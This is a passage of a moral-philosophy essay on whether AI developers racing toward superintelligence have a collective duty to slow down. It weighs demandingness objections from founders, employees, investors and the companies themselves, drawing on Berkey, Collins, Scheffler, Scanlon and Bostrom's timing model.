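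Brian Berkey's work suggests that we may need only a good account of individual duties. His exchange with Dietz is about effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good possible. Critics accuse the movement of neglecting political reform. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, reports that Berkey answers them with a dilemma. If my efforts would help bring about a reform, supporting it may well be the most good I can do, and effective altruists can recommend it. If too few others will support the reform, it is unreasonable to ask me to give it money that could meet somebody's urgent needs.

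Dietz replies with a case about two donors who want to rescue people from poverty. Each can give to a charity that will rescue one person per donation, or to a campaign for freer immigration that will rescue millions if both donors support it but nobody if only one does. If both give to the charity, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, so Berkey cannot fault either. But they have rescued two people when they could have rescued millions. Dietz thinks the effective altruists' principle is correct about individuals, and he doesn't conclude that either donor should have given to the campaign without the other. He thinks the principle is incomplete because it leaves out what the donors ought to do together.

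Dietz argues that a group can have an obligation that gives its members no new reasons to act, because we must not count the same good twice. If a life depends on what I do, I already have a reason to save it, and saving it as part of a group does not give me a second one. A life that does not depend on what I do gives me no reason to choose one option over another. He quotes Julia Nefsky, who doubts that a claim about a group is a moral claim at all if it does not imply that any individual should have acted differently. Dietz answers that what groups ought to do can matter in its own right, and that people who accept a collective standard may do far more good than people who aim only to satisfy an individual one.

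For companies that care only about the risk, I think Berkey's side has the simpler explanation. Each should propose that they all pace, and a credible proposal ought to be enough because the others would welcome it. A group obligation adds to this explanation only when the companies cannot communicate or will not listen. The idea is still useful then, because an inspector who examined each company's decision separately would find nothing wrong in Version B and would miss 720 million expected deaths.

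### What the companies could do and what they would do

Dietz's argument assumes that the companies can all pace even when none of them would. Someone might object that a group's options include only what its members would do. On that view, three companies all determined to race do not have all-pace as an option, so all-race may be the best combination open to them.

The objection makes sense from the point of view of one company. Regan counts the behaviour of people whom an agent cannot influence as part of that agent's circumstances, so if A cannot influence B and C, their determination to race is a circumstance A faces, like the price of chips. The objection makes much less sense for the group, because the determination of B and C is part of what the three companies are doing. Dietz argues that a group controls whether its members act together, even if an individual member does not.

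So the group's options depend on what its members could do together, while one member's options depend partly on what the others would do. The three companies' shared unwillingness to pace therefore doesn't excuse them. Although all three could have paced together, A should not be told to pace alone, because that would lead to 80 million expected deaths.

Woodard separates the two less sharply. According to Dietz, Woodard argues in *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation* that I can have some reason to do my part in a good pattern of action even when the others refuse to do theirs. This would explain why, in an example by Bernard Williams, it seems wrong for Jim to shoot one captive so that Pedro will release the other nineteen. By refusing, Jim would play his part in a pattern in which nobody shoots anyone.

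Dietz replies that such a reason could lead to disaster. In one of his cases, two people can save a million lives if both choose B and a hundred if both choose A, but no one if their choices differ. Suppose my partner chooses A. If my reason to play my part in saving the million is even a thousandth as strong as our reason to save them, it outweighs my reason to save the hundred, and I should choose B and let everyone die. In Version B, a reason of this kind would favour pacing alone if it were more than a ninth as strong as the group's reason. Woodard does not claim that the strengths are proportional, but Dietz thinks that any upper limit on the strength of such reasons would be arbitrary.

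On Jackson's more cautious principle, if a group act is right and the group performs it, then each member's part in it is right. Dietz objects with a rescue case. You and I are about to save two strangers when I learn that my child is in danger elsewhere. Even if we together ought to save the strangers, I ought to save my child. Dietz (2022), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, compares this with an example from David Copp, in which a prime minister ought to give in to kidnappers who hold her child, although her government ought to refuse.

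Dietz therefore prefers a weaker principle, on which, if the group will succeed if I do my part, I have a reason to do it, but not always a decisive one. *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons* (2019) objects that this principle has counterintuitive implications too. The dispute matters less for Version B, because if two companies are pacing, the third can cut the risk from 9 to 1 percent by joining them, and anyone who cares about the risk already has a reason to do that.

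### Whether slowing down is best for everyone

The example makes pacing look best because it counts only deaths from a catastrophe. If everyone's interests count equally, we must also count people who die of other causes while waiting for treatments that advanced AI might have provided.

Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them an average of 1,400 years. If it also has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, building it now raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any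 risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to about 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Pacing only delays it, so the question for the three companies is how long a delay is worth accepting. Bostrom's basic timing model gives the best delay as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

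where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Roughly, it is worth waiting another year if the year will take more percentage points off the risk of catastrophe than the percentage of people who will die during it.

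With a risk of 10 percent today, the best delay under the formula is zero if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, about 19 months if it removes half, and about a year if it removes nine tenths. Waiting isn't worthwhile when progress is slow, and the best delay shortens again when progress is very fast because there is soon too little risk left to justify waiting longer.

Under the same assumptions, if all three companies in Version B race and build superintelligence now, the average person can expect 90 percent of 1,400 years, or 1,260. If they all pace, the risk falls to 1 percent, but some people die during the delay. Pacing gives the average person more expected years if the delay is shorter than about four years.

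That figure depends heavily on Bostrom's simplification of an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, which for eight billion people means 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people now alive will not die for decades. If deaths stayed at that level, pacing would be better for any delay of up to about thirteen years. Gan's common rule would add 51 months to development, which is slightly too long at the constant 1-in-40 rate but well within the thirteen-year limit.

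The best delay usually gets longer if we give less weight to years of life in the distant future. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, or if we give extra weight to the worst off, since people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom's assumptions about whose interests count matter even more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers only people alive today, and he stresses in a note introducing the online version that other factors also affect which timeline is best all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, along with most of what people alive today want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

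The model also leaves out how the years are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe could instead stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, killing slightly less than 97 percent of people for certain would count as an improvement if the rest lived for 1,400 years, though hardly anyone would call that best for everyone.

Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for delay. Human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a delay of a few years would only postpone some of their benefits. Häggström quotes Bostrom's own 2013 estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. On that estimate, a reduction of nine percentage points would justify a very long delay. But some philosophers deny that we can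 wrong people by failing to bring them into existence, and the argument is weaker if AI systems that outlived us could have valuable lives.

Even someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should not wait until the risk from AI is zero, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be rational for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. If he is right, a developer's leaders could sincerely prefer more risk than is impartially best, even if they expected to die in any catastrophe.

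Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a separate objection, because three companies might have no right to impose an outcome even if it were best for everyone.

I think pacing is impartially best in Version B if it takes a few years, and probably even if it takes ten, provided it does reduce the risk by about nine points. It might be only slightly better for people alive today, but it is far better if future generations count too.

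The timing and form of the restraint also matter. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then being prepared to pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so a pause of a few months at that point could be worth more than an equally long one earlier. According to the summary of the paper by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

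Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could do more harm than good. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so progress afterwards could be sudden and harder to control. Some of these dangers are greatest when governments impose the pause, and he finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at only a few months, so a pause of a year or more at the most useful moment would require the leader's closest rivals to stop as well.

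## Whether the costs to members add up to an objection

Even if pacing for a few years is impartially best in Version B, founders' shares would lose value, employees might lose bonuses or jobs, and investors would earn less. They might all object that a duty to pace is too demanding.

### What one person can complain about

Philosophers first raised this kind of objection against act-utilitarianism. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes the breadth of a theory's demands from their depth. Act-utilitarianism's demands are broad because it requires people to do what is best at every moment and in every part of their lives, and deep because doing so would often require a large sacrifice.

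Bernard Williams, who devised the Jim and Pedro thought experiment, based his objection to utilitarianism on what he called ground projects. These are commitments that give someone a reason to go on living, such as a marriage, a political cause or a life's research. Utilitarianism requires people to abandon such a project whenever doing so would increase total welfare. Williams thought this unreasonable, because someone who gives up a ground project for the sake of the world may lose their reason for caring about the world at all.

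Samuel Scheffler turned a similar thought into a rule in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He would permit people to give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, but not unlimited weight. Suppose, for illustration, that they may multiply their own losses by 50. Someone who could produce 10,000 units of well-being for strangers by giving up 1,000 of their own may refuse, because 50 × 1,000 is more than 10,000. If the sacrifice were only 100 units, they would have to make it.

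Scheffler's rule limits demands by comparing the agent's sacrifice with the good it would do. Other versions of the objection set an absolute limit: no duty can reduce a person's well-being below a certain level, or no duty can impose more than a certain loss.

Anyone who makes this objection has to explain why a cost to the person who acts should count for more than a cost to the person who goes without help. Scheffler argues that people form their plans and commitments from a personal point of view, and that morality should leave room for that. This explanation is reasonable, but it is about individuals, and it is not obvious how to extend it to groups.

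### Dividing a large task

A large task may require little of each person if many people share it. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer calculates that £5 from everyone in circumstances like his would be enough to feed, house and treat the refugees from East Bengal. He argues that he may still have to give more than £5, because most people will give nothing.

The thought is more promising if the duty belongs to everyone together. When a thousand people share a loss of 1,000 units equally, each loses one unit, and 50 × 1 is far below 10,000, so nobody has a complaint. An organised group can also shift some of the burden from struggling members to those with more to spare. Some philosophers therefore hope to say that humanity must do a great deal about poverty or climate change without saying that anyone must give up very much.

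### Berkey's argument

Brian Berkey, whose dispute with Dietz concerned effective altruism, argues in *Collective Obligations and Demandingness Complaints* (2019) that this hope is mistaken. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who accept that a group has an obligation to deal with a large problem need a reason to deny that the group must do what is impartially best about it.
2. The only plausible reason is that doing what is best would demand too much.
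3. The complaints of individual members do not add up to one large complaint.
4. The group has no demandingness complaint of its own.
5. So the group must do what is impartially best.

One person is permitted to refuse a loss of 1,000 units, but a thousand people are not permitted to refuse if each would lose only one. Dividing the loss makes the duty easier to bear, which removes the excuse for doing less than the best.

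If spending another 1,000 units would again produce 10,000, the group must spend those too, and it must continue until further spending would do no net good or the individual shares become heavy. Berkey therefore suggests that collective obligations will tend to make heavy demands on individuals after all. He thinks individuals must at least not oppose their group's efforts to do what it should. An employee with no duty to slow a company down single-handedly might still have a duty not to campaign against its decision to slow down.

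The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a group might have reasons other than cost to do less than the best. A company may have made promises to its investors, for example. Three companies may also lack the right to decide humanity's future without its consent, as Häggström's view implies. The fourth premise concerns what a company could say on its own behalf, apart from the people in it, so it raises a different issue from the costs to members.

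### Whether losses to different people add up

According to Collins, Berkey supports the third premise by arguing that groups do not experience anything. If a thousand people each have a mild headache, their pain can be added up, but nobody has a headache a thousand times as bad.

John Rawls made a related point against utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). I can sensibly accept pain at the dentist's today to avoid worse pain next year, because I both suffer and benefit. Rawls thought that utilitarians wrongly treat a whole society as if it were one person. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives.

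T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) builds this idea into a moral theory. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it, and each person must object on their own behalf. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him immediately, however many million people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

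Rawls, Nozick and Scanlon worried about what a large group might do to one person. In Berkey's argument, the group's members are more like the viewers in Scanlon's example. Each would lose something, and they would like to weigh their combined loss against what someone else stands to lose.

Alastair Norcross defends adding small harms together in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He observes that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, yet few people think we are obliged to have one. We seem to accept some deaths for the convenience of a great many drivers. He also argues that one death is less bad than some large number of slightly smaller harms, each of which is less bad than some large number of still smaller harms, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death.

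The argument by small steps is hard to answer because it is hard to say which step fails. The speed limit is weaker evidence, because most people endangered by fast traffic also drive or receive goods by road, and each might accept a slightly higher risk for the convenience. But most people endangered by a race between AI companies own few or no shares in them.

Appeals to equality do not settle the matter either. Both sides often say that only their own view treats people as equals, but Muñoz (2024) argues in *Each Counts for One* that both are wrong. One familiar argument for counting numbers is that if we treat a choice between saving one person and saving two as a tie, the second of the two seems to make no difference. Muñoz replies that this assumes an extra person must break a tie, which goes beyond the claim that each person counts equally. If Muñoz is right, appealing to equality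 can neither establish nor refute Berkey's third premise.

In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in which claims add up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. For example, a thousand broken legs might together count against a threat of death, but headaches would not, however many there were.

Berkey's conclusion does not depend on fully refuting Norcross. If losses to different people do add up, then an impartial calculation has already added them, and pacing was best even after counting what founders, employees and investors would lose. To show that the group may still refuse, the members would have to add up their losses and then give the total extra weight, which in the example would mean multiplying all 1,000 units by 50.

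Scheffler's rule does not support that step. It allows me to favour my own interests, but not those of 999 colleagues. If *c* is what one member would lose, *C* is the total loss to all the members and *B* is the benefit to everyone else, then that member may refuse only if

50*c* + (*C* − *c*) > *B*.

With the figures above, the left-hand side is 50 + 999, or 1,049, and the right-hand side is 10,000. The extra weight applies to only one of the thousand losses, so a larger group does not have a proportionately larger complaint.

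A small family business might be an exception, because people's own commitments usually include their relatives' welfare. The exception hardly extends to a company with thousands of employees and millions of indirect shareholders, most of whom will never meet.

### Founders, employees and investors

Suppose that pacing would impose these losses on the people connected with each of the three invented companies:

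| People in one company | Number | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 5 | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Employees | 4,000 | $500,000 | $2 billion |
| Investors, mostly through pension funds | 20 million | $1,000 | $20 billion |

Almost everyone affected would lose $1,000, and no one would lose more than $10 billion. An industry spokesman could make the objection sound overwhelming by adding these losses together, which gives $72 billion for each company and $216 billion for all three.

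The objection fails in this case even if the losses are added up. If all three companies pace instead of racing, expected deaths fall by 720 million, at a cost of $300 for each death averted. The third premise makes a practical difference only when pacing would do much less good. If pacing lowered the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, it would avert 800 expected deaths, at a cost of $270 million each. Someone who thinks that losses add up could then object that the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who follows Scanlon would instead have to ask whether any one founder, employee or investor has a strong enough complaint.

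The founders lose the most, but their complaints are probably the weakest. If each founder's wealth fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, a floor on well-being would not protect them. A cap on losses might, but it would be strange if people had stronger moral protection the more they had to lose.

Scheffler's rule does not help the founders either. If two of the companies are already pacing, a founder who controls the third can cut the risk from 9 to 1 percent by joining them, which means 640 million fewer expected deaths. Even if losing half a fortune were as bad for the founder as dying, the rule would permit a refusal only if it let people give their own lives more than 640 million times the weight of anyone else's, and a multiplier that large would permit almost anything.

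In *The demandingness of morality*, Berkey (2016) argues that philosophers who want morality to be moderate should distinguish between moderate principles and moderate demands in our actual circumstances. A principle that lets people give their own interests 50, or even 50,000, times as much weight as those of others can still require enormous sacrifices when enough lives are at stake.

A founder might instead appeal to Williams and argue that building advanced AI is their life's work. That is a stronger complaint than one about money. But a company that paces its development still trains new models, so the founder could continue the project, though more slowly.

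The employees have a stronger case. Half a million dollars may be most of what an engineer has saved, and an employee who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country. But much of this complaint is about how the company divides the cost. The founders could cover the employees' whole $2 billion loss in share value if each gave up another $400 million. Schulz's *So What's My Part?* treats dividing a collective duty into individual contributions as a problem of distributive justice, and that seems the right way to look at the employees' position. If the company has put too much of the burden on them, it should divide the burden differently, but it still has to pace.

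The investors' objection depends most on adding up individual losses. A loss of $1,000 would matter to many savers, but it is small compared with somebody else's life. It is also doubtful that investors count as members of the company in the relevant sense. Collins reserves the term for people who are committed to abiding by a group's decisions and help carry them out, and most people with a pension could not name the companies their fund holds shares in.

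### When the burden on one member is too great

Premises 3 and 4 don't cover the possibility that a group's duty might fail because it would be too demanding for one particular member, even if we don't add up the members' burdens and the group itself has no complaint. A group can act only through its members. *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2016), by Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith, considers this as a possible reason to think that groups owe less than individuals do.

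According to Collins, Berkey addresses this possibility only briefly, saying that one person's complaint will never be in proportion to the good that a group can do. Collins objects that this assumes the controversial view that a complaint gets weaker as the good at stake grows. If there is instead an absolute floor, the size of the good makes no difference.

Suppose a plan to pace would require one engineer to die. With a multiplier of 50, she would have to accept if the plan saved more than 50 lives. If there is a floor, she could refuse however many lives it saved. Collins has therefore found a gap in Berkey's argument, though perhaps not a large one. Many people believe that nobody is obliged to die to save 51 strangers, but fewer would say the same about 720 million. And a floor would not excuse a founder who would still have $10 billion.

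Pinkert's *When are collective obligations too demanding?* (2018) starts from the burdens on members. Collins describes him as analysing group complaints that are equivalent to members' complaints, while accepting that groups might have other complaints too. An account of this kind focuses on the person whom a plan would burden most. It also suggests that a burden on one member should defeat the group's duty only if no fair way of dividing the work would avoid it. If three people can carry a piano downstairs without injury, the fact that it would crush any one of them alone is no reason to leave it where it is. Likewise, the $2 billion loss to the employees does not defeat the duty, because the founders could cover it.

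Collins agrees that heavy burdens on members may sometimes cancel a group's duty, but denies that this makes the duty too demanding for the group. Her example is an organisation that exists only to pursue justice and wears out its staff. The staff might have good grounds for complaint, but from the organisation's point of view, every extra hour they work serves its only goal. Collins compares the staff to third parties. If keeping my promise to a friend would make you suffer terribly, your suffering may release me from the promise, but it does not make the promise too demanding for me.

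One could reply that the staff are not third parties, since they impose the costs on themselves by doing their jobs. Collins answers that the part of a person's life spent working for the organisation imposes the cost, and the private part bears it. This is a strained way to describe someone who is too tired to see her children. As Collins acknowledges in a note, it might also imply that my interests as a consumer are external to me as a giver to charity, in which case nobody could ever complain that charity costs them too much. She answers that the parts of a private life belong together more closely than a private life and a job do, but she admits that the question needs more discussion.

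Whether an employee's loss is a cost to the agent or to a third party affects how much weight her complaint has. Scheffler's rule may multiply a cost to the agent, but a cost to a third party counts no more than the same loss to a stranger. On Collins's view, then, an engineer who loses her savings can ask her company to take that loss as seriously as it would take anyone's, but the company cannot give it extra weight merely because she works there. The company may still owe her special treatment for another reason, such as a promise in her contract.

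Marcus Hedahl and Kyle Fruh gave a different reason in 2022 to doubt that sharing a duty will make each member's burden light. They argued that some burdens cannot be divided. A country can spread the financial cost of a war across all its taxpayers, but each soldier who dies loses a whole life. Hedahl and Fruh criticise discussions of humanitarian war that consider only the nation's total sacrifice and overlook the limits on how the nation can distribute it. A lottery could give every soldier an equal chance of dying, but somebody would still die. They think such cases are far more common than they first appear, so making a duty collective will often leave the demandingness problem unchanged or make it worse. They also believe, contrary to Berkey, that a group's own complaint can sometimes block a duty.

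Their first argument is a good reply to the assumption that a shared duty must be easy. It is less effective as a defence of racing, because founders, employees and investors would mostly lose money, which is easy to divide. Some losses are harder to divide, such as a forced move abroad or the end of a twenty-year career. A company could often prevent these by keeping people on and moving them to safety work, and any it could not prevent would still be much smaller than the loss of a life.

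The companies could face larger burdens that they cannot divide among themselves. If pacing bankrupted the weakest of the three, the other two could hire its staff and compensate its investors, but they could not share the closure itself. Any remaining complaint would be about the loss of the company.

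## Whether a duty can ask too much of a company itself

If pacing bankrupted C, the weakest of the three invented companies, C would no longer exist even if A and B compensated everyone connected with it. Berkey's fourth premise is that a group has no complaint of its own that a duty demands too much. That premise would be false if C could object on its own behalf to ceasing to exist.

The premise matters even if the three companies hold the duty to pace jointly. A, B and C then share the burden as members, much as employees do within one company, and a heavy enough burden on one member might defeat the whole duty. But that helps C only if a burden on C matters apart from the burdens on the people connected with it.

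### The gallery, the petrol station and the oil firm

Intuitively, a duty can be too demanding for an organisation. Peter Singer demands a great deal of individuals, but he does not think art galleries must give their money to the global poor. "They were set up for a different purpose," he writes in a passage quoted in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, and giving the money away might breach their founding deeds and provoke lawsuits from donors.

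In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Collins adds the case of a small family-owned petrol station. The climate would benefit if it sold sustainable energy instead, but its margins are thin, entering a new industry is expensive, and another petrol station would soon take its place. The change might put it out of business. It seems fairer to expect regulators, customers and voters to push the station towards cleaner energy and help it pay for the change.

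Scott Wisor made a similar point in 2014 when he wrote that campaigners who urge investors to sell fossil fuel shares are in effect telling energy companies to stop being energy companies. Collins takes him to think this demand is ridiculous. According to *Why Fossil Fuel Divestment Is Working* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), a reply to Wisor, he also argued that the campaign would achieve nothing. That is a separate objection, because a company can ignore even a reasonable demand.

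A frontier developer could similarly object that it would stop being a frontier developer if it stopped training frontier models. Collins thinks such objections never show that a duty asks too much of the organisation itself.

### When nobody in the company bears the cost

Collins uses the example of an organisation that exists only to pursue justice, and exhausts its staff, to argue that a duty can be too demanding for the people in a company without being too demanding for the company itself. This is meant to hold even if the staff's complaints have a common cause and so form a single pattern.

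A group can also bear a burden when no member does. Suppose giving the vote to foreigners affected by Swedish law would weaken Sweden's sense of political community, but no citizen minds. Collins thinks the state might still prefer to keep that sense of community, in which case the reform would frustrate its preference. This is possible because a group can prefer something that none of its members prefers. For example, the curators of a gallery might each favour a different kind of older art and compromise on contemporary art.

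So if C has a complaint of its own, it must be that pacing would frustrate C's preferences. This complaint is strange in the Swedish case, since nobody would miss what the state loses. Collins doesn't think the complaint succeeds in that case or any other, but she first considers the best arguments for it.

### Why people's projects get protection

Collins calls a preference deep if an agent has held it for a long time, bases many other preferences on it and regards it as one of its most important. She considers only deep preferences that are otherwise morally permissible, because a lifelong commitment to racism, for example, doesn't excuse anyone. A person might have a deep preference for raising children well, and a frontier developer might have one for training the best AI models. Collins grants for the sake of argument that morality must leave room for people's deep preferences, then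 asks whether the usual reasons for this also apply to companies.

Garrett Cullity gives one reason. If I can help you contact a long-lost friend with little sacrifice, I ought to do it. That implies that you are permitted to contact your friend, so to be consistent, I must also be permitted to pursue similar projects of my own. Collins replies that we don't think companies must help one another in this way. The law may require technology companies to share code, but only for the sake of the wider economy. An employer may owe its staff parental leave, but this can't justify similar projects of its own, because companies don't have children.

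Her reply is too sweeping as a claim about all groups. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, she and Holly Lawford-Smith suggest that Australia and New Zealand have special obligations to help each other after a natural disaster because of their shared history. But they find it hard to see how two banks competing in the same market could have such obligations. AI companies are more like the banks. Few people would say that OpenAI ought to help Anthropic train its next model merely because Anthropic wants to train it.

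Another defence appeals to fairness. Liam Murphy thinks that nobody has to make up for other people's failure to do their share, and if everyone did their share, most people could keep their deep preferences. Collins accepts that it may be unfair to treat similar groups differently, as when a funding body holds one university to a higher standard than another. But fairness between oil companies might mean that all of them must give up oil. Likewise, it might be unfair to require C to pace while A and B race, but not to require all three to pace.

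The last defence appeals to Williams's ground projects and Scheffler's personal point of view. Several philosophers, including Berkey, say that these matter only in conscious beings. Collins does not rely on consciousness, because Williams and Scheffler write about commitments and reasons rather than feelings. She argues that a company's projects come from a decision-making procedure that its founders imposed on it. A child's convictions develop through a complicated interaction with her surroundings, and her parents cannot install a procedure that determines them. A company therefore has less control over its projects than a person has over hers.

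This is the least convincing step in Collins's argument. Some people get almost all their convictions from a strict upbringing, while a company can spend years revising what its founders gave it. Collins and Lawford-Smith also say in their joint paper that many forces besides free choice shape people's aims, and that firms and states can genuinely choose to change theirs.

The appeal to consciousness is simpler and works better. Pacing might deprive C's founder of a ground project, but that complaint would be the founder's, not C's. If everyone at C found equally meaningful work elsewhere, no one's life would have lost its point.

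### What a company cannot do

Collins explains the intuitions about galleries and petrol stations in two ways. The change may heavily burden other people, in which case their complaints count but the company has none of its own. Or the company may be unable to make the change. On the common view that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, it would then have no obligation to change.

A group's constitution, in Collins's sense, determines what the group can do. It includes the form of the group's decision-making procedure and its fundamental ends, those it cannot abandon within a given period, and it need not be a legal document. Suppose some friends form a basketball team and decide everything by discussion until they agree. The team cannot have an obligation to start knitting blankets immediately, because it has no way to adopt that goal in time. By next year, though, the members could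 have agreed to become a knitting circle, even if we might then call it a new group.

What a group can do therefore depends heavily on the period considered. Collins points out that a group that cannot do something now may be able to take a step now that would let it do so later. If doing it later would still be worthwhile, the group can already have an obligation to take that step. Permanent limits are very rary, because almost every decision-making procedure includes a way to change it. She allows a possible exception when a constitution gives the group's purpose as "including but not limited to" something. Read literally, this wording lets the group add purposes but never drop the original one.

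Collins argues that a group can have obligations that its present procedures don't recognise, and compares such a group to a racist colleague. He cannot simply decide to lose his prejudices today, but this doesn't excuse him from working on them.

Her treatment of ExxonMobil is more debatable. She thinks its long-term fundamental end may be supplying energy, and that selling oil is only a deep preference about how to do so. She cites its ventures into biofuels, wind and solar power as evidence. But almost any action fits a company's end if we describe that end broadly enough, as selling ice cream would fit "making money". A better question is what decisions a company's procedure could reach, and by when. ExxonMobil's board could approve a gradual move out of oil, however we describe the company's purpose.

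### Whether groups and people are on a par

*Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* appeared a few years before Collins's paper on demandingness and seems to contradict it. It defends parity, the view that groups and individuals have equally strong obligations of the same kinds. For instance, both can be obligated to keep promises, avoid harm, help people in need and make up for past wrongs.

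Collins and Lawford-Smith consider whether morality should ask less of groups because people create them for specific ends, or more because groups don't feel anything. They reply that neither point separates groups from people. People also have ends that are central to their lives, such as being a good parent, and morality cannot override such ends in either kind of agent. A group's members may also feel its losses. For example, many fans would be miserable if their football team abandoned its fundamental aims.

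In her later paper, Collins says that groups' deep preferences, which a note equates with the earlier paper's constitutive ends, are "up for moral grabs". The two papers therefore disagree about whether morality can override a group's most important ends. They also treat members' feelings differently. The earlier paper uses the misery of football fans to show that groups are not so different from people, whereas the later one would count that misery as a burden on people outside the group agent.

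People and companies might still be on a par if duties can ask more of people. Some philosophers, including Brad Hooker, explain limits on individuals' duties partly by what people are psychologically able to do. If inability were the only limit, it would apply to people and companies alike, but people could no longer refuse a duty merely because it would ruin their life's work. Collins leaves this open. Her later view about companies is better supported, because the earlier paper relies on what people usually think about individuals' ends, while the later one examines whether the reasons behind that thought extend to groups.

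This change is compatible with the earlier paper's claim that both have the same kinds of obligations, and with its answer to the worry that people will pay twice. An engineer might already give as much to charity as morality can require of her, and then lose money because her company has a duty to pace. Collins and Lawford-Smith deny that her private duties always come first. If the company's duty is far more important, she may have to do her part in it and give less to charity.

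### Whether a company matters in its own right

Berkey and Collins would have to reconsider if companies had interests that mattered morally. *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025) argues that companies have moral standing because they have computational intelligence tied to preferences. Kenneth Silver had reached a similar conclusion by arguing that companies are sentient, but the paper holds that moral standing does not require sentience. On the paper's view, C's closure might be bad for C even if it was bad for nobody else.

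The opposite view seems more plausible when we consider other ways of wronging a company. In *Group Agents and Moral Status*, Lovett and Riedener (2021) imagine a lawyer making the absurd plea that a judge should not break up Standard Oil because it has a right to life like any human being. But if you promise the University of Oxford that you will set up a graduate programme and then go on holiday instead, you do seem to have wronged the university.

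Lovett and Riedener explain the difference by arguing that organisations have no welfare, and that what we seem to owe them we owe to their members. People benefit from willingly taking part in a successful group agent, such as a good restaurant or an orphanage that cares for thousands of children. Breaking a promise to the group tends to interfere with that benefit. Breaking up Standard Oil also interfered with it, since the company was John D. Rockefeller's great project, but consumers and competitors had more at stake.

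On their account, C's closure involves a further loss. An engineer who moves to A on the same salary may miss what C's staff were achieving together, and money would not fully compensate her for that. But this is another individual complaint, and it must be weighed against the interests of everyone a catastrophe would kill.

Suppose, though, that C does have moral standing, and that closing would be as bad for it as death is for a person. If Scheffler's rule applied to companies, with the earlier multiplier of 50, C could refuse to close if closing would save fewer than 50 lives. But if A and B are already pacing, C can prevent 640 million expected deaths by joining them. Only an absolute rule that no duty may require an agent to sacrifice its existence would protect C, and that rule would also protect a criminal organisation. Collins thinks we should demand that the mafia end its own existence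 if it is able to do so in the long term.

### Slowing, stopping and closing

For an actual frontier developer, slowing down is the easiest of these demands to meet. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes a continuous series of overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" and says that new models drive its revenue. If so, frequent releases are a means to commercial success and a leading position, and a strong preference for that position would not make the company unable to give it up.

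The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI "responsibly" and for humanity's long-term benefit. This commitment does not specify how fast Anthropic must develop AI. The same article reports the founders' belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and business. If they are right, slowing down unilaterally might do less good than it seems, but that would not prevent Anthropic from deciding to do so.

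Ending all training of new frontier models fits the certificate less well, because the company is supposed to develop AI as well as maintain it. But the word "responsibly" would be meaningless if it never allowed the company to stop. A company that stopped could still run its existing models, repair them and study their safety. It would be more like an oil firm moving into another kind of energy than an organization switching to unrelated work.

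A duty to close would be the most demanding, and justifying it would require an argument that nothing less was enough. In the invented example, pacing is enough. If pacing bankrupts C, its closure is a side effect of the duty rather than something the duty requires, and A and B could prevent it by supporting C. Similarly, it seems right that people who want the petrol station to change should help to pay.

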